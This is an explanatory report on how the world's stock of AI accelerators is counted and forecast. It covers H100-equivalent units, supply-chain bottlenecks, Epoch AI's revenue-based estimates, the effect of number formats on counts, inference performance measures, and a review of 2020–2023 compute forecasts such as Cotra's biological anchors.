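# AI accelerators: projected and actual growth of the world's stock, 2020 to 2026

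## What an AI accelerator is and how its growth is counted

AI accelerators are processors specialized for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Companies use them to train AI models and then to run the finished models in response to users' requests. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, named for the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI progress, does much of the public counting of these chips.

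Forecasts of this growth matter outside the chip industry because the supply of accelerators limits how large a model a company can train and how many people can use it. The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes this mainly to larger clusters of chips, the biggest of which now hold more than 100,000. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites a breakdown in which about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs.

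Forecasts of AI therefore have to include assumptions about chips, which are explicit in takeoff models. A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI systems contribute to their own development. It needs a hardware input because the experiments that lead to better models and the AI systems that would run those experiments both use accelerators.

### Operations per second and the H100

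A neural network, the type of program behind current AI, produces its output through vast numbers of multiplications and additions. Most of these do not depend on one another's results, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many more of them at once than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, and a chip's computing power is usually measured by the number of operations per second listed in its specification.

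Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022, is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A single H100 running nonstop at that speed would take about 160 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while 10,000 of them would take about six days. Chips run below their rated speed in practice, so real training runs take longer, and AI companies buy accelerators by the tens of thousands to shorten them.

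The H100 became the unit for comparing AI chips, with one H100 equivalent (H100e) defined as the computing power of one H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of estimated shipments, uses this unit because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because people can picture a number of H100s more easily than a number of operations with twenty zeros. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also counts in H100e but uses a slightly different conversion rule.

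### From the wafer to the data center

Nvidia's engineers design the H100's circuit for one particular process at the factory that will make it. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Nvidia then sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Google, Amazon and AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, also send their designs to TSMC, so it makes nearly all of the world's AI chips.

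TSMC starts with a logic wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 millimeters across. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it through a mask and etch away the exposed parts, building up layers over hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The finished wafer usually goes to a separate plant, which cuts it into rectangular dies. Some dies are defective, so the number of processors a wafer gives depends on the yield, the share of dies that pass testing.

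The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips and running electrical connections vertically through the silicon. According to Epoch AI, HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the advanced packaging process that most accelerators depend on. An H100 package holds the GPU die and six memory stacks around it, although the common versions of the chip ship with only five enabled.

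Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its products. Accelerators usually run in groups. A typical H100 server holds eight, and the most common system for Nvidia's later Blackwell generation is a rack of 72. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database explains that Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of them. The servers need a building with networking, cooling and a lot of electricity. Most owners are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025.

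Some accelerators take a different route. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, while the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. US export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips.

Forecasts depend on every step in this chain, because output can grow only as fast as the scarcest part. A processor die is not a finished product until TSMC has packaged it with memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks and finds that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. It counts some Blackwell chips at the end of the third quarter of 2025 as having used logic wafers but no packaging or memory, because TSMC had not yet packaged them.

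Long lead times are the other difficulty. Nvidia reports that it has waited more than 12 months for some supplies, and that it has paid premiums and deposits and signed long-term agreements to secure capacity. It therefore has to commit to a level of output long before it knows what customers will want. The company acknowledges that it has had shortages after underestimating demand and surplus inventory after overestimating it. A forecaster looking a year ahead is partly predicting the results of orders that Nvidia and its suppliers have already placed.

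### Units, dollars, additions and stock

Someone who writes that "AI chips" will triple may mean the number of chips, the money spent on them, the computing power delivered in a year or the total computing power in the world. Forecasters often switch between these measures, which differ widely. The table gives Epoch AI's rounded estimates for three chips in the first quarter of 2024.

| Chip | Units shipped | Computing power (H100e) | Spending on chips |
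|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 551,000 | 551,000 | $13.8 billion |
| Google TPU v5e | 416,000 | 83,000 | $1.1 billion |
| Nvidia H20 | 139,000 | 21,000 | $1.7 billion |

Google's TPU v5e came to three quarters of the H100 and H200 total by units, but 15% by computing power and 8% by spending. The H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia heavily downgraded for sale in China, cost about $80,000 per H100e, against $25,000 for the H100 itself. Growth rates also depend on the measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before, but their computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the mix had shifted to stronger models.

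Dollar figures for AI chips depend on who is paying and what the amount covers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, cost about $6,400 to produce. In March 2024, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced a price of $30,000 to $40,000. In a 72-chip rack, the cost per chip was between $44,000 and $49,000 on one analyst firm's figures, which include the rack's processors, cables and switches but not the building or its power supply. The TPU spending in the table is what Google paid its supplier, and an outside customer would presumably have paid more. Converting a forecast of data-center investment into a forecast of chip sales therefore requires an estimate of the share spent on chips.

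The remaining confusion, between additions and stock, distorts growth forecasts the most. Additions are the computing power delivered in one quarter or year. The stock is the total of all additions so far. An invented example, in thousands of H100e, shows how the two diverge.

| Year | Additions | Growth in additions | Stock at year's end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
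| 2 | 4 | 4x | 5 | 5x |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5x | 15 | 3x |
| 4 | 20 | 2x | 35 | 2.3x |
| 5 | 20 | none | 55 | 1.6x |

Growth in additions slows every year and stops in year 5, yet the stock still rises by more than half that year. The opposite mistake is to infer growth in additions from growth in the stock. A factory planner who saw the stock triple in year 3 and expected additions to triple in year 4 would prepare for 30, but the actual number is 20.

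In 2025 the world's stock tripled, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The stock grew faster than additions because additions had grown even faster in the preceding years. If additions settle at a constant rate of growth, the stock's growth converges on the same rate. If additions grow 2.5-fold every year, for instance, the latest year's deliveries eventually make up 60% of the stock and the last two years' 84%. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals because old chips are such a small share of a stock growing this fast.

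The stock, in this sense, is a count of chips delivered. Some of them are not yet installed or powered, so the computing power online at any moment is smaller. The total also doesn't show who controls the chips or what they are used for, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately tracks the chips that exist, the companies that own them and the developers that use them. A stock in H100e measures the chips' combined computing power relative to an H100. Roughly 20 million accelerators had shipped by late 2025, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a stock of more than 15 million H100e, since many of the chips counted are weaker than an H100.

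### Annual factors, doubling times and Nvidia's calendar

Some authors give growth as an annual factor, the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year, and others as a doubling time. To convert, let *g* be the annual factor. After *t* months the quantity has grown by *g* to the power *t*/12. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

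| Annual factor | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25x | 10.3 months | 58x |
| 2.5x | 9.1 months | 98x |
| 3.3x | 7.0 months | 391x |

A small error in the estimated doubling time can cause a large error in a forecast of the total. Starting from the same size, a stock that doubles every seven months will be nearly six times as large after five years as one that doubles every ten months.

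A growth rate also depends on the period it covers. Epoch AI first reported growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, and later 2.5x a year since 2024. The earlier period includes 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew at roughly 6x a year after the release of ChatGPT. The later period excludes that surge, so a reader can't infer a slowdown from the two rates without accounting for the different dates.

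Nvidia's fiscal years are also easy to misread. Each ends in late January and is numbered for the year in which it ends, so it runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar. Fiscal 2025 covered February 2024 to January 2025, which is nearly the same as calendar 2024. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) lists the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026 as the second quarter of fiscal 2027.

Nvidia's fiscal 2024 roughly covers calendar 2023. While sales were doubling every year, confusing fiscal and calendar years could introduce a much larger error than any in the forecast itself. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so a correct forecast for calendar 2024 would appear too high by a factor of 2.4 if checked against the fiscal 2024 figure. Data-center revenue also includes networking equipment, which has made up 15% to 20% of it in recent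 years, so Epoch AI starts its estimates from the narrower revenue line for computing products. It then spreads each fiscal quarter's chips evenly over the calendar months, which makes the timing slightly less accurate when sales are rising fast.

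## How the stock is estimated, and how number formats change the count

Chip companies do not consistently report how many accelerators they ship, so every figure for the world's stock is an estimate. Epoch AI relies mainly on revenue, which companies have to report. It divides the revenue from AI chips by the price of a chip to estimate how many were sold. The result depends heavily on the assumed price. When the chips are converted into H100e, the result also depends on the number format used to compare their speeds.

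### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports from data-center computing products, which was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. A little of this comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of the revenue as hardware. It then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give partial ones when they present quarterly results. For example, Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of data-center computing revenue in the next quarter. Dividing each model's revenue by its estimated price gives the number of chips, and multiplying that by the model's speed relative to an H100 gives the total in H100e.

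Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia receives between $33,000 and $42,000 for each B200 in a rack of 72. At $37,000, near the middle of that range, the quarter with $11 billion of Blackwell revenue corresponds to just under 300,000 chips. Each performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they add about 740,000 H100e. Two of the quarter's three months fall in calendar 2024, and Epoch AI's database lists about 201,000 B200s for the last quarter of that year, roughly two thirds of the estimated 300,000.

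The price is the least certain part of the estimate. Published H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some cover only the chip and others cover its share of the price of a whole server. In one cost breakdown, an eight-GPU server sells for about 38% more than the GPUs inside it. Nvidia earns the extra only on servers it sells itself, which made up about 20% of its data-center revenue according to a 2023 estimate. Epoch AI therefore uses price ranges of $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 sold in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2025. If the true price is 10% below the assumed price, the estimated number of chips is 10% too low.

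Epoch AI's estimate can be checked against totals that Jensen Huang disclosed in late 2025. He said that through October Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200) for $100 billion, not counting China. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the same chips. At roughly $30,000 per chip, that revenue implies 4.2 million chips, close to Huang's number, and Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million. But Huang's figures imply an average price of $25,000. At that price, $126 billion would have bought 5 million chips, and Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million.

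The agreement on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Huang's and Epoch AI's revenue figures also still differ by $26 billion. Huang may have rounded heavily, or Epoch AI may have included revenue from server parts and from the L40, a cheaper data-center GPU that it does not count separately. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, so the L40 could explain only a small part of the difference.

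Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Huang disclosed. His slide showed 6 million because he counts the two dies in each package as separate GPUs. The gap is too large to be a rounding error, since 2.54 million packages contain only about 5 million dies, not 6 million. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper instead of Blackwell, or assumed too high a price by treating every Blackwell chip as part of a top-end rack.

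The two errors partly cancel. Epoch AI's estimates for Hopper and Blackwell add up to 6.8 million chips, compared with Huang's 7 million. Measured in H100e, the shortfall is larger, about 7%, because the undercounted Blackwell chips are more powerful. Even that is small compared with the stock's growth, since a stock that more than doubles every year grows by 7% in about a month.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

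Google has kept most of its TPUs for its own data centers, so Epoch AI estimates their number from what Google pays Broadcom. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI chips in fiscal 2024, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of such revenue, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed that it spent about $1 billion with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

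TPUs have no list price to divide spending by, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up the cost of the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, then adding Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. At 50% it would sell for $2,000, and the same spending would buy 25% more chips. Epoch AI's median price for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000. Epoch AI also has to judge which TPU models were in production in each quarter, and relies largely on conversations with industry experts to do so.

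Estimates made without revenue data can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of them. It based this on satellite images of data centers built for Anthropic, Amazon's statements about those sites, and guesses about what share of all Trainium2 chips the sites held. A month later Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. The first estimate was 1.8 times the announced number. The difference, about 700,000 H100e, was about 5% of the 15 million H100e that Epoch AI was reporting worldwide.

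For Huawei, Epoch AI chooses among outside estimates. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the more powerful 910C for 2025. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department gave a total of only 200,000 chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely within China. Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis because its work was more detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers convert to only about 390,000 H100e at Epoch AI's own rates, and the Commerce Department's total converts to less than half of that.

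For most individual chips, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Nvidia's intervals are narrower. Epoch AI estimates 551,000 H100s and H200s for the first quarter of 2024, with an interval of 467,000 to 647,000. Its estimate for Google's TPU v5e is 416,000 chips, with an interval of 307,000 to 548,000. Because Nvidia supplies over 60% of the computing power, the world total is more certain than the figures for most other designers.

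### What the totals leave out

Epoch AI's totals understate the stock because they leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and the products of startups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these probably make up less than 10% of global AI computing power. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. The totals also include retired chips and chips that are not yet running, so they overstate the usable stock.

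The database's starting dates affect growth rates more than the present stock. Its records start in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Chips from before 2022 hardly matter to today's total, but leaving them out makes the 2022 stock too small and its early growth too fast. In the January 2026 edition, about 25% of the computing power added in the first quarter of 2024 came from Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so part of the jump in the raw totals between 2023 and 2024 comes from the change in coverage.

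### Counting at 16, 8 and 4 bits

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to represent each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits, and INT8 is an 8-bit format for whole numbers. A circuit that multiplies shorter numbers takes up less of the chip, so designers can usually double the operations per second each time they halve the number of bits. One chip therefore has several speeds, and anyone who adds up different chips has to choose which speed to use.

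Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second, in FP8 or INT8, by the H100's. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* instead uses total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation. Doubling the operations per second by halving the bits leaves this score unchanged. US export controls also use total processing performance, and the think tank IFP notes that the H100 exceeds their thresholds almost tenfold. Epoch AI uses the same measure to track performance per dollar.

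For most older chips, the choice makes no difference. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 312 trillion 16-bit ones. The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast in both formats, so an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e at 8 bits, at 16 bits and by total processing performance. Google's TPU v4 is an exception because it performs 8-bit operations no faster than 16-bit ones. It counts as 0.14 H100e by Epoch AI's rule but would count for twice as much at 16 bits.

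Errors can be larger for newer chips, and a feature called sparsity can also add to them. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications if two of every four neighboring values in a network are zero. The "sparse" rating assumes the developer has prepared the network this way, while the "dense" rating assumes the chip performs every multiplication. Sparse ratings are usually twice as high, and companies often advertise them. The table shows Nvidia's ratings, in trillions of operations per second, for chips in ordinary eight-GPU servers. Chips in Blackwell racks are rated about 10% higher.

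| Chip | FP16 dense | FP16 sparse | FP8 dense | FP8 sparse | FP4 dense | FP4 sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 3,958 | not supported | not supported |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 13,500 | 18,000 |

At dense FP8, the B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100. Comparing different number formats gives a higher ratio. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second, which is nine times the H100's dense FP16 rating. Using the B200's sparse FP4 rating raises the ratio to 18. A forecaster who used the ninefold figure would count a million B200s as 9 million H100e instead of 2.3 million.

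The missing factor of four comes from the change of number format. H100 owners could already gain a factor of two in operations per second, without buying anything, by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Takeoff models usually treat better use of existing chips separately from hardware growth, so a hardware estimate that includes a change of format may count the same gain twice.

Even the careful rules give different counts for the B300, an upgrade of the B200. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*, the B300 has 1.5 times the FP4 computing power of the original Blackwell. Its FP8 rating is no higher, so both chips count as 2.3 H100e by Epoch AI's rule. But the B300's FP4 rating is three times its FP8 rating, so it counts as 3.4 H100e by total processing performance calculated at 4 bits. As the B300 replaces the B200 in Nvidia's sales,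 the gap between the two rules' totals will grow.

### How soon developers use a new format

The faster rating is a real gain only if developers can use the format without making their models noticeably worse. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out GPUs, gives three conditions for FP4: the chip must support it directly, the software that runs the model must have FP4 code, and the model must tolerate the loss of precision on the intended task. One way to reduce that loss is block scaling, in which each small group of numbers shares a scale factor so that a 4-bit format can cover a wider range of values.

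Adoption of 8-bit formats has taken years, and has been slower in training than in inference (running finished models). The H100 had FP8 hardware when it began shipping in late 2022. By early 2026 Epoch AI understood that the major AI companies were widely using 8-bit formats for both inference and training, so it chose 8 bits as its standard. *AI Inference Glossary*, from SemiAnalysis, still describes BF16, a 16-bit format, as the one in which most models are trained. These accounts can both be true, since most models do not come from the largest companies. They suggest that wide use lagged the hardware by up to three years at the leading companies and by longer elsewhere.

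If FP4 takes as long to come into use, much of the 4-bit speed of the Blackwell chips sold in 2025 will have gone unused in their first years. Inference should adopt it sooner than training, because a company can convert a finished model to FP4 and compare its answers with those of the 16-bit version before putting it into service. A training run that fails because of low precision can waste weeks of computing. Counting every chip at 8 bits is therefore a reasonable compromise for now, although it leaves out Blackwell's extra speed on inference that already runs at 4 bits.

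### Memory, communication and the Inference Performance Index

Operations per second can also understate what a chip can do. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and in inference the fetching often takes longer than the multiplying. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), each stored in 8 bits. They take up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them to produce each token, a word or part of a word. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read all the parameters about 48 times a second. Its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 passes a second, at two operations per parameter, so with one user they would be idle more than 99% of the time.

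Companies get around this by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that each reading of the model produces a token for every user. With about 300 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the model from memory. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for each conversation, known as the KV cache, and an H100 has only 10 of its 80 gigabytes of memory left for them. The H200 has the same processor die but 141 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 71, enough for about seven times as many conversations of the same length. It also reads memory 43% faster. Epoch AI's rule counts both chips as 1 H100e.

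Models are often too large for one chip, so chips must also exchange data with each other. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, increase the demands on both memory and data transfer. SemiAnalysis found that their long conversations strain the capacity of high-bandwidth memory, and that much of each request repeats text the system has already processed. Reusing the earlier results saves arithmetic, but the system has to store them and move them to the right chip. A rack in which 72 chips can exchange data quickly has an advantage in this work that operations per second don't measure.

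In November 2026 Epoch AI published a measure that takes this into account, Jason Li's *Inference Performance Index*. According to Epoch AI, it compares chips for inference using memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Applied to the sales database, it shows much faster growth than the H100e count. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents (agentic inference) grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The average H100e could therefore do nearly 80% more of this work than a year earlier.

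An earlier figure for memory supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that total memory bandwidth, the rate at which all AI chips together can read their memory, was growing 4.1x a year, compared with the 3.3x Epoch AI had estimated for computing power two months before. Total bandwidth had reached 70 million terabytes per second, equivalent to 21 million H100s. Bandwidth is only one of the limits on inference, but it is easier to check than a combined index because it comes straight from the chips' specifications.

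Tests on working systems also show gains much larger than the rise in operations per second, though the gains vary widely with the task. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt while keeping response times within set limits. On this test, Nvidia reports that its B300 racks served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. For inference more generally, Nvidia claims 50 times Hopper's output per megawatt. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis's own tests, posted on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki, Blackwell racks produce up to about 100 times as much as H100s when each user needs fast responses, but the advantage shrinks when a system serves only a few users at a time.

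These are best cases, and two of them come from the manufacturer. Software also changes the results after a chip has shipped. Nvidia says that improvements to its inference software made some tasks run up to five times as fast on Blackwell racks within four months. If an index included such gains, measured capacity could rise in a quarter with no chip deliveries.

The 4.6x figure is the better guide to how many AI agents the world's chips can run. It is less useful for training, where a chip processes many tokens each time it reads the model and is more often limited by arithmetic. The fair test of an older forecast of AI chips is the 2.6x growth in 8-bit computing power, not the 4.6x figure, because forecasters have usually counted operations per second or H100e.

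## Forecasts made between 2020 and early 2023

Most long-range forecasts of AI computing from these years were made before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and chip orders began to surge. Forecasters mainly wanted to know when a company could afford to train a much more capable model, so they predicted the size or cost of the largest training run, or the computing power that a dollar would buy. Hardly any of them predicted how many accelerators the world would have.

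### Cotra's path for the largest training run

The landmark forecast of the period is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, published in 2020 while she was at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution (the "anchors"). She then estimated when someone could afford it.

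Her hardware forecast combines a price and a budget. In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and this amount doubles every 2.5 years up to a maximum of 10<sup>24</sup>. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, measured in 2020 dollars, and its cost doubles every two years. Spending stops rising this fast when it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which itself grows by 3% a year. Until either limit applies, the largest run *t* years after 2025 is

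$1 billion × 2<sup>*t*/2</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 2<sup>*t*/2.5</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 2<sup>0.9*t*</sup> operations

For 2030 the formula gives 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations at a cost of $5.7 billion. Given a US GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020, spending would reach the ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2042, and the price limit would not apply until the late 2070s.

The 2.5-year doubling time was a compromise between Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Cotra's reading of the decade to 2018, which suggested a doubling only every three to four years. She shared the report in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

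A rough check supports Cotra's values for 2025. The largest clusters that year had more than 100,000 chips. Running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s complete 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months. If each chip costs $30,000 and lasts three years, using them for that long costs about $320 million. Servers, networking, buildings and electricity might double that to $640 million. The training run Cotra projected was therefore feasible in 2025 and would have cost somewhat less than she expected.

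Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, revised the forecast from her 2020 report. She gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, up from about 15%, and a 60% chance by 2050. Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040. Her three main reasons were that she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, she thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and AI had progressed faster than she expected. None of these reasons concerns the price or supply of chips.

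### How long training runs could keep growing

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, asked how long this growth could continue. Their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated the cost of this computation from Google's cloud prices for TPUs. If the trend continued, the largest training run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than the annual GDP of the United States by June 2026.

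Cheaper chips would have delayed the date only slightly, to November 2026 if computing per dollar doubled every four years, and by less than a year even if it doubled every two. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. They suspected that it had already broken, because OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used less than a fifth of the computation needed to match the trend.

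They were right that the trend would break. The rate they had ruled out was about three times the 4.1x a year that researchers later measured for the period since 2010. But they also expected AI developers to rely more on better algorithms and less on buying computing power, and they underestimated how much companies would spend. Their example of a very large model had 100 trillion parameters and would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year at a cost of over $2 billion, which they thought a nation-state could afford. At the speed they assumed for each GPU, this is about 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly the same as the training run Cotra projected for 2025. Within four years private companies had clusters large enough to train such a model.

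Lohn and Musser also made one of the few estimates of chip supply from this period. Nvidia was selling about 75 million GPUs of all kinds a year and earned 37% of its revenue from data centers. They assumed that data centers also received 37% of the GPUs, or 28 million. Nvidia reportedly had 80% of the market for data-center accelerators, so they estimated that all companies together sold about 35 million a year.

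That was far too high, as they suspected. A data-center GPU costs much more than a gaming card, so 37% of revenue corresponds to a much smaller share of units. Epoch AI's later count of roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025 averages about 5 million a year from 2022, although it leaves out some cheaper data-center GPUs. The error has little effect on the argument. They estimated that by December 2025, the trend would require every data-center accelerator in the world to run for three years to train one model. With growth of 11.5x a year, a tenfold error in the supply moves that date by only about a year.

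Researchers at Epoch AI started from a slower trend. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022), by Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, drew on a dataset of more than a hundred notable models, in which training computation had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning. That is 4x a year. They expected growth to fall back eventually to the older rate, a doubling about every 20 months, and modeled the change as gradual:

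*g*\* = *g*<sub>DL</sub><sup>*w*</sup> × *g*<sub>M</sub><sup>1−*w*</sup>

Here *g*<sub>DL</sub> is the growth rate of the deep learning era, *g*<sub>M</sub> is the older rate, and the weight *w* falls from 1 in 2022 towards 0. How quickly *w* falls depends on how long companies can keep raising their budgets. The three researchers gave a 75% weight to the fast trend lasting about eight more years, 20% to twelve years and 5% to eighteen.

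In the median of 10,000 simulated paths, the largest run grows by an average of 3.6x a year, from 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 to 4.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2030. That rate is close to the long-run trend of 4.1x. The 2025 value looks low, since 100,000 H100s could finish such a run in just over three weeks.

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called these numbers projections rather than predictions, and they deliberately forecast neither prices nor spending. At the price of compute Cotra forecast for 2030, the projected run would cost $29 billion, about five times what she expected to be spent on a run that year. Anyone who accepts both her prices and this projection has to expect much faster growth in spending than she did.

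Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting tournament, expected much slower growth. They included superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* matches the tournament's questions to Cotra's inputs. The median forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024, and the answers for later years imply that this cost would double every 8.4 years. By the rough cost estimate above, $35 million pays for about six days on 100,000 H100s. Even the most aggressive answers, $70 million with a doubling every 6.7 years, were far below Cotra's projection.

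### Computing power per dollar

Cotra had based her price path on limited evidence, but a much larger dataset soon supported it. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each GPU's 32-bit operations per second by its price and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the result. They did the same for several smaller groups of GPUs.

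| GPUs | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 | 1.33x |
| Used in notable AI research | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 | 1.40x |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 | 1.26x |
| Compared at 16 bits | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 | 1.35x |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred the result for all GPUs. They suspected that the faster rate for AI research came partly from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, rather than from faster improvement in the hardware itself. They also concluded that Huang's law, Jensen Huang's claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years (1.9x a year), did not describe the whole period. They declined to project the trend forward.

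Progress since then has been somewhat faster than one doubling every 2.5 years. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016 after adjusting for inflation, with roughly 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price. Over about nine years, that is a doubling every 1.7 years, or 1.5x a year. The comparison uses total processing performance, apparently at the GB300's 4-bit rating. At the 8-bit rating, the gain would be a third smaller and the doubling time about 1.9 years.

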